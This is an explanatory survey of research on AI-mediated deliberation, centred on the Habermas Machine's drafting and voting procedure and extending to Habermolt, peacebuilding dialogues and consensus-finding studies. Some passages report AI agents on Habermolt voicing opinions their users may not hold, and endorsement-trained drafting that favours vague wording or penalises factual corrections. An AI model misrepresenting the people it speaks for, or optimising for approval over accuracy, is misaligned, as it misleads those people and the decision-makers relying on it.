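Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed the idea into the Habermas Machine and published their results in *Science*. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), to whom they attributed the view that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. The procedure for each question takes about 15 minutes:

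1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A drafting model, again a retrained Chinchilla, writes 16 candidate statements from all the opinions.
3. A smaller reward model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The program counts the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several such winners.
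5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of that choice. The drafting model uses the critiques, along with the opinions and the chosen statement, to write revised candidates, and the program runs new simulated elections.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then say whether they prefer the winning revision or the original winner.

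Tessler and colleagues call this caucus mediation because the members communicate only with the machine. The machine takes in a paragraph or two from each person and returns a statement. Unlike a human mediator in private meetings, it does not ask questions or relay offers between the parties.

The system is trained to produce statements that people endorse. The researchers trained its reward model mainly on how people had ranked statements by agreement, and less on ratings of writing quality. When they removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement.

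This training does not directly reward a statement for being true or for reporting each opinion correctly. It does encourage correct reporting to some extent, because members will probably give a low rank to a draft that misrepresents their views. It does much less to discourage factual errors, because members who share a false belief will not rank a statement lower for repeating it.

### Choosing one statement from several

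Which statement a group agrees with most depends on how the program combines the members' preferences. Suppose three members of a group hold the majority view and two hold the minority view, and the model has drafted four statements. Statement A puts the majority's case sharply, B puts the minority's case sharply, C is vague, and D is a specific compromise. The ratings below are invented.

| Statement | Each majority member's rating | Each minority member's rating | Total | Lowest rating | Head-to-head votes |
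|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (majority's case) | 7 | 1 | 23 | 1 | Beats B, C and D |
| B (minority's case) | 1 | 7 | 17 | 1 | Loses to all |
| C (vague) | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | Beats B |
| D (specific compromise) | 6 | 4 | 26 | 4 | Beats B and C |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats each of the others wins. If there is no such statement, the method uses chains of pairwise victories to find a winner. Here A wins every comparison by three votes to two, although the minority members strongly dislike it. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which suits a machine that writes many similar drafts.

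Adding up the ratings gives D, with 26 points. Looking only at the least satisfied member gives C, because nobody rates it below 5. Bakker and colleagues had used a formula from welfare economics that covers both of these rules and everything between them. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the members' scores, the value of a statement is

[(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α)),

where α measures how much the designer dislikes inequality. When α is 0, this is the average score. As α approaches 1 it becomes the *n*th root of the scores multiplied together, which also favors D. As α grows without limit it approaches the lowest score, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who thought a society should do the best it can for its worst-off members. With the ratings in the table, D wins when α is below 2 and C wins when it is above.

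In practice, changing the rule made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues had groups rate statements chosen by the average, the product or the lowest of the predicted scores, and none of the rules did best even on the measure it was meant to maximize. In one comparison, statements chosen for the highest average satisfied the least satisfied member more than statements chosen to make the lowest score as high as possible. The researchers suggested that the average rule was already raising the lowest scores. Another possible reason is that the drafts were too similar. The rules select different statements only if the drafts include some as different as A, C and D in the table, and 16 drafts from one model working from the same opinions may be much alike.

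The drafting model has a good deal of power, because a three-to-two majority can impose a statement only if the model has drafted it. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism for making its drafts diverse or representative, beyond avoiding exact duplicates. They also explain the advantages of rankings over ratings. Adding up ratings assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it may reward people who overstate their views.

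### What the experiments found

The experiments with the Habermas Machine involved 5,734 participants, all living in the UK. To compare it with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues put 439 people into 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. None were professional mediators. The researchers trained them to write group statements and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred, much as Hale and Gratch paid for deals. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This comparison did not include the critique stage.

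The machine's statements were about 20% longer than the amateurs', but people endorsed them more even after the researchers adjusted for length. A panel of 155 raters who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, the two measures that come closest to fidelity.

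The researchers then measured whether people's own positions had changed. Each person rated a claim such as "Taxes are too high" before and after a session. Group agreement is the gap between the share of members on one side and the share on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. Across three main sets, which included 349 groups in all, agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points on average. When one member of a group of five changes sides, the score typically moves by 40 points, so a rise of about 8 points amounts to one net change of side for every five questions a group discussed. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

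Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions with no mediator and no group statement, and their agreement didn't change. Exposure to other views is therefore not enough to explain the rise in agreement, and the cause remains unclear. Members may have found better reasons in the machine's statement, or they may have deferred to a polished text that seemed to speak for the group. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people who saw more majority-leaning statements moved further toward the majority. That counts against simple repetition as the cause, but people could still defer to a statement because they think everyone else accepts it. The effect may not depend on AI, since groups converged about as much in rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

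Participants' own accounts are consistent with a modest effect. They reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30.1% of rounds and no change in 60.3%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of their current view. Evidently, some had kept their position but preferred the machine's wording of it.

To see whose views shaped the text, the researchers used a program that represents a passage's meaning as a list of numbers. With these they placed each opinion and each group statement on a line between a plain yes and a plain no, then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statement. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29, equal to their share. After the critiques it rose to 0.36. The measure is rough, as where people's written opinions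 fell on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in their stated positions. It also shows only which way a text leans, so it could give a minority full weight in a statement that gets their reasons wrong.

Although the revised statements leaned toward the minority, members on balance moved toward the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of groups, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Perhaps dissenters find it easier to change their minds once they see their objection taken seriously in the statement. They may also give way because the statement makes losing more comfortable. These measurements can't distinguish the two explanations.

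The machine also sometimes added ideas of its own. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, describes a discussion of compulsory voting from the supplement to the *Science* paper. The winning statement mostly opposed compulsion but proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. This addition was inaccurate as a report of what the group thought, but it may have been useful as a proposal, and the members had a chance to reject it. A mediator who never goes beyond what the parties have said will miss some of the best compromises, so a system that both reports the group's views and proposes compromises ought to mark which sentences are new.

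Finally, Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly. In a citizens' assembly, a representative sample of the public discusses policy and usually makes recommendations. With the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes such assemblies, they recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023. Agreement rose about as much as before, and on five questions opinion across the groups shifted in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The shifts on national pride, the minimum wage and climate policy were weaker. The average position on Brexit did not move detectably.

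When separate groups shift the same way, the model may have pushed them. The researchers tested whether groups moved further toward "agree" when their statements leaned further that way than their own opinions did. They found no significant relationship, though the estimate was positive and came from a fairly small number of groups. The test also measured only which side a statement took, so it would miss any influence from the choice of arguments.

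### When the group's opinions are wrong

In most citizens' assemblies, members hear from experts and question them before deliberating, but participants in this one went straight to giving their opinions. Support for a smaller prison population therefore rose by 15 percentage points without anyone presenting evidence on how prison affects crime. The members may have reached a sensible view, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

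The Habermas Machine did not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues say that ill-informed opinions could lead it to write an ill-informed statement. In one example from the 2022 system, three people discussed lowering the speed limit, and one of them wrote that driving faster increases pollution and that lower limits would improve fuel efficiency. The other two mentioned neither pollution nor fuel efficiency, but the group's statement, written in the first person plural, called for more public education about how driving too fast affects both. The claim is reasonable, but the system did not check it, and a false claim could have entered the statement in the same way.

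Members can use their critiques to correct a mistake if one of them knows better, but aiming for endorsement can penalize the correction in the next vote. Suppose that statement D in the table rests on a false claim that all five members believe. They rate D as they would if the claim were true, so the falsehood doesn't affect which statement wins. Now suppose that one member spots the error, and that the corrected version of D appeals less to the majority, who rate it 5 instead of 6. D's total drops to 23, and under the rule that adds up ratings, the vague statement C now wins with 25.

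Seeking a group's endorsement won't always make a statement less accurate. People may value a correction, and a group with a well-informed member may come to prefer the more accurate statement. The experiments don't show how often either happens, because the researchers used policy questions that had no answer key and did not separately score the factual claims in the statements.

Tessler and colleagues defended their approach partly on democratic grounds. Citizens' assemblies assume that free and fair discussion can produce legitimate agreement, and any process that relies on what citizens think will sometimes reproduce their mistakes. The researchers argued that anyone using the machine for real decisions should embed it in a larger process with safeguards such as expert testimony. That is a fair answer to the objection that one tool doesn't do everything, but the evidence so far comes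 from using the machine without those safeguards. If members heard experts first, their opinions would probably be better informed, though someone would still have to check that the group's statement reported the experts correctly.

They also argued that endorsement needn't mean that everyone holds the same view. A member may endorse a statement as the result of a fair process, in what they call "settled disagreement." The machine's statement could then accurately describe where the members agree and where they don't. However, the endorsement question was "do you personally agree with this statement?" Someone can answer yes to a statement that describes a disagreement, but the question isn't about whether the description is accurate. Neither the training nor the voting rule favors a statement that describes the members' differences over one that blends their views. If settled disagreement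 is the aim, developers could ask members whether the text states their own view correctly, and train the reward model on the answers.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues wrote that they had "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information in the original design, and proposed several ways to address it. Before the group meets, an AI assistant could help each member learn about the topic, test assumptions and correct misinformation, using the web or a balanced set of documents that the organizers had vetted. It could also coach people who struggle to put their views into words. During the discussion, a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. Alternatively, members could challenge one another's factual claims in a separate discussion, with AI helping them find sources.

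These proposals add accuracy at different points, and some are safer than others. Vetted documents are easy for all sides to inspect, but whoever selects them can tilt the outcome. A private assistant can answer a member's own question, but nobody else sees the answer, and Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching carries a risk of manipulation. They describe a balance between improving a discussion and "cooking the books" by silencing minority views. The proposal for challenging claims follows Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts. The paper suggests using the machine's own voting method to decide which corrections have enough support for everyone to see. This would bring in more information, but because the group would vote on the corrections, one that most members dislike might never appear.

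The paper also partly addresses fidelity. Organizers could show members what the reward model predicts they would prefer and let them correct those predictions. For large groups, the machine could first write statements for small groups and then combine these in stages, so that people could check each step. Tessler and colleagues propose this partly because a single statement for a thousand people might be short and bland. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no new experiments on these ideas.

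### Whether this is what Habermas meant

Some scholars of democracy object to agreement as an aim. In the fullest criticism, *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine's designers misread Habermas. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way. That doesn't mean the discussion should end in agreement, and in a 2022 article Habermas called consensus "unattainable." He cares instead about the procedure, in which people give reasons and answer objections, and anyone can reopen the result later.

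The members of a Habermas Machine group write in private and never address one another, and the program predicts what they will accept. Palomo Hernández concludes that people who change their minds in this process do so because of a calculation about what is acceptable, not because another person persuaded them. He also objects that the participants had no say over what to discuss, because an AI generated the questions and the designers removed those they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments.

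Part of this criticism concerns accuracy. In Palomo Hernández's account, Habermas valued political argument because it lets people test claims and improve their beliefs. If I say that short prison sentences increase reoffending, you can ask how I know, and I have to give a reason or back down. In the machine's procedure, you might object to the claim in a critique, but I would see at most the next version of the group's statement and might never learn that anyone had challenged me. We have less reason to think an agreement is correct if it has been tested less.

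Palomo Hernández's criticism goes too far in places. He argues that the design rules out ending without explicit agreement, but a group can rate every statement poorly, and Tessler and colleagues allow for statements that record agreement on one point and disagreement on another. He also describes the designers' idea of fairness as utilitarian, which fits the averaging in the 2022 system better than the voting in the 2024 one. The two methods lead to different statements in the table above. Open argument can fail too. In the experiment without mediation, people saw one another's opinions directly and came no closer together, but they couldn't reply to one another, so it did not test the discussion Habermas had in mind.

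In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the Habermas Machine risks becoming a "consensus machine" and that much of the value of deliberation lies in the friction the machine avoids. He notes that the *Science* paper did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more. In reply, Tessler and colleagues cite surveys in the paper's supplement, in which participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt one. This answers part of his complaint, but participants can learn about a view without coming to respect the person who holds it.

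Sætra also worries that people who think an AI has no side may examine its statements less critically. If so, the impression of impartiality that helps its statements gain endorsement would also weaken the critique stage, the only point at which members can catch its errors.

In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object instead to treating a political problem as one that technology can solve. Spang and Coeckelbergh's letter responding to the *Science* paper, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, raises a problem that applies to the simulated election, where every member has one equal vote. On whether to raise the retirement age, a roofer of 62 has much more to lose than a student of 20, but the program counts their rankings equally. Giving the roofer more weight would require somebody to judge what each person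 stands to lose, and that judgment could be right or wrong.

### When AI representatives deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine requires people to write, read and vote. Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), removes most of that work by giving each user an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join discussions without asking the user. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the available statements and may propose a new one. The site uses the Schulze method to pick a winning statement from the agents' rankings, and updates the result as agents join or users make changes. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

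The main problem here is fidelity, because an agent can report views that its user doesn't hold. Low and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how similar the opinions in each discussion were, where higher scores mean more similar. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone scored 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar.

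The agents were probably filling gaps in their notes with whatever language models tend to write about the topic. The evidence is suggestive but limited, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may differ from those who don't. If this explanation is right, it matters a great deal for a system that measures agreement, because agents with the same default views will agree easily, and the result will look like common ground among their users.

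Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. No users took part in the comparison. Instead, two language models judged whether each statement represented the users and whether a policymaker could act on it. The website's own method produced the most representative statements, while a single model told to be specific wrote the most actionable ones. Low and colleagues concluded that designers must trade one quality against the other. But when the judges had to choose on each user's behalf between a specific statement and a plain summary, one chose the specific statement 26% of the time and the other 87%, so the trade-off depends heavily on which model does the judging.

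Habermolt users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. But of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some may never have looked. In the Habermas Machine, the reward model's predictions only determine which statements people see, and people then rank those statements themselves. On Habermolt, the agents' rankings are final unless a user changes them. Correcting an agent's notes affects only what the agent writes in future. Its earlier opinions and rankings stay in place until the user finds and changes each one, so people can still be counted as supporting a winning statement they disagree with.

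## Tests of whether agreed statements say anything

Even when people sincerely support a statement, it may commit them to very little. Choosing statements by approval makes this more likely, because each specific commitment gives somebody a reason to object. Compare three statements about pay in the United States:

1. Employers should pay workers fairly.
2. Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.
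3. Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $18 an hour over three years, give small businesses a stipend to help them pay it, and fund the stipend with a tax on the richest 1%.

Hardly anyone would reject the first statement, because someone who wants no minimum wage and someone who wants $30 an hour can both call their own policy fair. People who oppose any increase would reject the second, as would some who think $15 is too low. The same people might reject the third, along with others who dislike the subsidy, the tax or the wait. If one person in ten rejects each commitment, independently of the others, 90% of people accept a statement with one commitment and 59% accept a statement with five.

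Real objections aren't independent, and a commitment can also win people over. The stipend might persuade shop owners who would have opposed the wage increase alone. A specific compromise can therefore be more popular than a vague statement, but somebody has to find the right one, while vague statements can win support on almost any topic.

A commitment that everyone accepts is harder to find in a large group. If each person independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a commitment, a group of five accepts it unanimously 77% of the time, and a group of 100 does so less than 1% of the time. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance," though they have tested only small groups. They propose combining small groups' statements in stages, which would let people check each step, but each merger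 could also drop details.

### Common ground among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe an attempt to find agreement during a war. Between April and July 2024 they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organizations. They treated the participants as three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue, and then about 120 people from all three took part in a joint one.

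In each dialogue, people answered questions anonymously online and voted on some of one another's answers, and a program estimated the votes they hadn't cast. The program calculated each answer's approval rate in every group and kept the answers whose lowest rate in any group was high enough. This measure, max-min agreement, gives a small group as much power as a large one. A second method, borrowed from Community Notes, restored answers that bridged the main divide but seemed unpopular with some demographic subgroup. A GPT-4 model, instructed to keep the participants' own words, condensed the remaining answers into a few statements. Native speakers and representatives of each side reviewed these statements, and then all the participants voted on them and ranked them.

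| Statement | Lowest approval in any group | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| *To world leaders* | | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
| Recognize both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |
| International fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | 93% | 3 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 4 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |
| *To people in the region* | | |
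| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Recognize both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

These figures are high for a time when many people doubted that a joint dialogue was possible. But everyone who took part was already a peacebuilder, so the figures are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general.

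Konya and colleagues suggest that methods based only on approval "may have a natural bias towards anodyne statements," and that this makes it harder to find common ground concrete enough for a peace agreement. They did not measure the bias. They published only the statements from the joint dialogue that were meant for outside audiences, so readers can't compare them with more specific statements that failed.

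The published figures show that approval and importance can differ. The demand to end the occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest approval of the ten, yet participants ranked it second among the messages to the region. They gave self-determination the highest approval but ranked it fourth. Among the demands to leaders, the ceasefire and hostage release ranked first by a wide margin. Its score implies that, on average across the three groups, about three-quarters of people or more put it first. A program choosing one demand by max-min agreement would have picked the inclusion of civil society instead, though the two differ by only two percentage points, or about one person in groups of this size.

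The statements also differ in how much action they require. Anyone can see whether a ceasefire has begun, although the demand for one doesn't specify its terms or how hostages would be released. A leader could meet the call to recognize both sides' trauma by giving a speech and changing nothing else.

Being more precise can also help people agree. Israeli Jewish participants had said that justifying the October 7 attack would cross a red line. When facilitators from both sides reviewed this, some worried that it would stop people from discussing why the attack happened. They settled this by distinguishing claims that the attack was morally right, which crossed the red line, from explanations of its causes, which did not. With vaguer wording, each side would have had to discover the difference during the joint dialogue.

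### Measuring content and support separately

To test whether popular statements are empty, researchers need a measure of content that doesn't depend on popularity. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used one to study a program that teaches people to find consensus. Users draft a policy and see its predicted support among 90 US residents, whom an AI had interviewed about the minimum wage and whether companies should favor domestic job applicants. The language model GPT-4.1 predicts each person's support from their interview. Its predictions matched the views interviewees had stated beforehand 82% of the time.

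The researchers asked 44 university students to draft policies on both topics and offered a $50 bonus for the most popular proposals. Some students, chosen at random, could listen to recordings of the interviewees explaining their reasons. The others saw only how predicted support was distributed. The researchers then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, score the quality of every draft:

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

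V is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 for nonsense. S runs from 0 to 3 and measures how specific the policy is. J runs from 0 to 2 and measures whether the statement gives reasons. P is 1 if the statement accommodates competing concerns and 0 if it doesn't. The call for fair pay at the start of this section scores 0. The $15 minimum wage scores about 0.22 because it names a figure but gives no reason and doesn't accommodate competing concerns. The $18 plan scores about 0.67, and adding a clear reason would bring it to 1.

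Both groups of students raised their predicted support from around 50% to between 70% and 75%. Drafts by students who could hear the recordings averaged 0.46 for quality, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Most of that difference came from making room for other people's concerns. Specificity was nearly the same, at 1.68 and 1.57 out of 3. Hearing people's reasons therefore seems to have helped students answer objections, but there is no good evidence that it made their policies more concrete.

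In interviews, some students described learning to be vague. One who had no recordings tried to sound neutral by adding words that "kind of mask the meaning." Another, who had recordings, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better." GPT-4.1 only predicted support, so it may have rated this wording higher than the interviewees would have. Still, the students' experience shows that an incentive to maximize approval can teach vagueness, and a model trained on the same signal could learn it too.

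A high quality score doesn't mean a statement is accurate. Ravi and colleagues scored whether a statement gave a reason, without judging whether the reason was good. A proposal to raise wages because unemployment had doubled would get full marks for justification even if unemployment had fallen.

### A formal test of common ground

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) ask when a statement should count as common ground. They object to the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. Instead, they build on the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. It gives every coalition of voters veto power that grows with its size.

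A coalition that makes up a share *t* of the voters blocks a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than 1 − *t* + ε of all the alternatives. When ε is 0, a coalition of 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the alternatives. Raising ε makes blocking harder. A statement's critical ε is the smallest value at which no coalition can block it, so lower is better and 0 is the best possible.

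In the earlier example of a group split three to two, the four drafts were the majority's case (A), the minority's case (B), a vague statement (C), and a specific compromise (D).

| Statement | Coalition that blocks it | Drafts they all prefer | Share needed to block | Critical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (majority's case) | Minority, 40% | B, C and D (75%) | Over 60% | 0.15 |
| B (minority's case) | Majority, 60% | A, C and D (75%) | Over 40% | 0.35 |
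| C (vague) | Majority, 60% | A and D (50%) | Over 40% | 0.10 |
| D (specific compromise) | None | | | 0 |

Only the specific compromise passes the test. The test rejects A, which would win under the Schulze method. It also rejects the vague statement, because the majority likes enough other drafts better.

However, the result depends on which drafts the model writes. Suppose it writes five versions of C that people find interchangeable, and one each of A, B and D. The minority now prefers six of the eight drafts (75%) to D, so it can block the compromise. Nobody can block all the vague versions, and one of them wins. If a model habitually writes bland text, this criterion may select bland text even though every coalition keeps the blocking power it is entitled to. Chooi and colleagues accept that the choice of drafts matters and say that whoever sets up the process must make the mix of drafts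 broadly acceptable to the voters.

To find a good statement, their program collects a sample of drafts and picks people at random, one at a time, to strike out the remaining draft they like least, until one is left. The number of drafts it needs depends on how small an ε the organizers want, not on population size. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many drafts.

Chooi and colleagues tested a related veto rule on simulated voters. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini played 100 fictional people, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule chose from only 20 statements using the rankings of 20 voters, and the researchers judged its choice against all 100 voters and statements. The veto rule's average critical ε was at most 0.0014 on every topic. The Schulze method averaged between 0.003 and 0.011, which is still low.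 Plurality voting, in which the statement with the most first choices wins, did worse than random selection on every topic.

They also had a GPT model write common-ground statements. When the model was given the 20 voters' rankings of the 20 statements, what it wrote did well on most topics. When it was given only the statements and had to merge them, what it wrote did worse on four of the six topics than a statement picked at random from outside the sample, though most of the gaps were small.

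The model did much worse when all the voters were conservative. When it knew only the topic, its statement on abortion had an average critical ε of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a random statement and 0.001 for the veto rule. When it was also given descriptions of the voters, its average fell to 0.11. The model was apparently looking for common ground among a broader public than the voters it was serving, so its statement failed to reflect their views as well as to win their agreement.

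Chooi and colleagues didn't measure whether the winning statements in their experiment were vague. Simulated voters may also react to vague wording differently from people who have to live with the policy.

### Surface agreement in simulated legal disputes

An empty agreement may look like a settlement that both parties accept but neither likes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, looked for such settlements using AgentMediation, a system in which language models play the mediator and the parties. They simulated more than 14,000 mediations, based on 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. The mediator hears each side, receives the established facts, proposes a solution and bargains with the parties over it.

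The researchers recorded four results. They counted a mediation as successful if every party accepted the final solution. Each simulated party rated its own satisfaction. A model acting as judge read the whole exchange and rated how far the parties had converged on the main issues, which the researchers call consensus, and how likely they were to end up in court. All ratings run from 0 to 100.

When Chen and colleagues told every party to be accommodating, putting the other side's interests first, 97% of mediations succeeded. Consensus was 75.5, but satisfaction was only 53.4. They interpret this as "surface-level consensus," in which people agree outwardly but remain unhappy.

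The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Consensus exceeded satisfaction by 22 points for accommodating parties, but also by 15 to 17 points when all the parties collaborated, compromised, avoided conflict or had no instructions about style. Only the extra five to seven points can be due to accommodation. The two ratings also come from different raters answering different questions, so the size of the gap has no clear meaning. Accommodating parties also had the lowest litigation risk, at 16.75, whereas one would expect hidden resentment to raise it.

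A simulated party also has no needs for the settlement to neglect, so a model told to put the other side first may report modest satisfaction just because it is continuing the role. When legal experts scored a sample of cases, their satisfaction ratings agreed only modestly with the model's, with a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed no better with one another. Agreement between the model and the experts was higher for consensus (0.52) and litigation risk (0.67). Experts found the simulations hard to tell from mediations that legal experts had reconstructed from 20 case descriptions, but those weren't transcripts of real sessions either.

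Chen and colleagues also tested the mediator's legal knowledge, which has more to do with accuracy. With no special instructions to the parties and no legal database, 82% of mediations succeeded. Without the database, the same model cited only 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for the disputes. Letting it look up ten provisions per case raised this to 36%. A settlement can be fair without citing the right law, but when the mediator misses most of the relevant provisions, the parties may not know what a court would have given them.

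### When vagueness is useful

The best-known defense of leaving things unsaid is *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do. They may all want to protect endangered species, for instance, although some think humans have duties to nature, others worry about ecosystems, and others hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. If they had to agree on a reason first, they might never protect anything. Leaving the reason open also lets people cooperate without declaring one another's deepest beliefs wrong.

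Sunstein's example is vague about reasons and definite about the action, which is the reverse of a call for fair pay. In the jersey dispute, the parties could agree that the buyer will return the jersey by Friday, the seller will refund the full price, and both will delete their reviews, without settling whose mistake it was. Each would know what to do next, so the missing explanation need not matter. An AI mediator that also pushed them to agree on the explanation could wreck a good settlement.

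Sunstein also discussed agreements in which people accept a general principle, such as a constitutional right to free speech, but still dispute how it applies. These can work if somebody has the authority to apply the principle later, as courts do with constitutions, or if the parties will know more by then. Otherwise they may only postpone the quarrel. If the buyer and seller agree on "a reasonable refund," they will have the same argument again when the seller sends $10.

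Sometimes a vague text leaves a disagreement unresolved but still helps the parties negotiate. In 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which in English calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict." It doesn't specify whether this means all of them, and governments have argued about it ever since. But Egypt and Israel could both cite the resolution when they negotiated at Camp David in 1978.

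A mediator can check whether an agreement merely postpones the dispute by asking each party privately, before anyone signs, what the agreement requires them to do next. If the answers conflict, the parties have agreed on the wording but not on what it means. They may still choose to sign, knowing that they disagree. An AI mediator could ask hundreds of people this question as easily as two.

### What might keep the content in

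Konya and colleagues want automated measures of concreteness that a program could combine with approval. The Agora study suggests that a model can supply such a score, since Claude's specificity ratings agreed closely with those of two human coders (kappa 0.90). But the comparison covered only 12 statements, the same ones the coders had used to refine their instructions. The study also doesn't show what happens when a system selects statements by that score. Models rewarded for approval might remove numbers and deadlines, and rewarding specificity instead might make them add arbitrary ones. A safer design would set a minimum level of approval in every group and then show people the most specific statements that reach it. In the peacebuilders' final vote, a minimum of 80% would have kept the demand to end the occupation under consideration alongside the more popular messages.

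Another approach is to publish several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues developed a way to choose statements that represent the population in proportion. With five statements and 100 people, each statement stands for 20 people. The method guarantees that no 20 people would all rate some other possible statement above the highest rating any of them gives the statement that stands for them. A minority of that size can therefore get its view into the results without weakening it to suit everyone else. Ordinary summaries don't ensure this, and they tend to under-report minorities.

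The guarantee assumes that a model can find the statement a given set of people would rate highest. Chooi and colleagues point out that this is much harder than sampling drafts, and in practice a model can only approximate it. When Fish and colleagues used the method to summarize opinions on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt that the five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. This is good evidence that the statements were faithful to participants' views. But the five statements only describe the disagreement, so a group that has to act must still choose among them or bargain.

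Attaching dissents to a joint statement would keep one text for the group to act on while recording what it leaves out. Appeals courts do this when judges disagree. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could help participants write dissenting notes on factual claims, but they haven't tested it. A dissent might make the main statement more specific, because the majority would no longer need wording that everyone could sign. People might also be less willing to compromise, since they could put their objection in a note. Researchers could test this by giving half the groups the option to dissent and scoring the main statements for specificity.

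Mediators can also try to improve the discussion before there is any text to agree on. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot helped people examine their own views without trying to bring them together. The researchers assigned 1,173 people in the United States to 391 groups of three to discuss federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by police. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

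Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, on which groups score higher for giving reasons, respecting other views and looking for consensus. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, enough to put about 62% of them above the typical video group. They also outscored the groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

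People who used the chatbot changed their minds earlier. About 30% moved on the seven-point scale before the discussion began, compared with 17% of those who watched the video, but by the end the average change was similar in every condition. During the discussion, the distance between a group's most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points in the chatbot groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.37 in the video groups. People still converged when the chatbot's instructions left out agreement, perhaps slightly more than in the other conditions.

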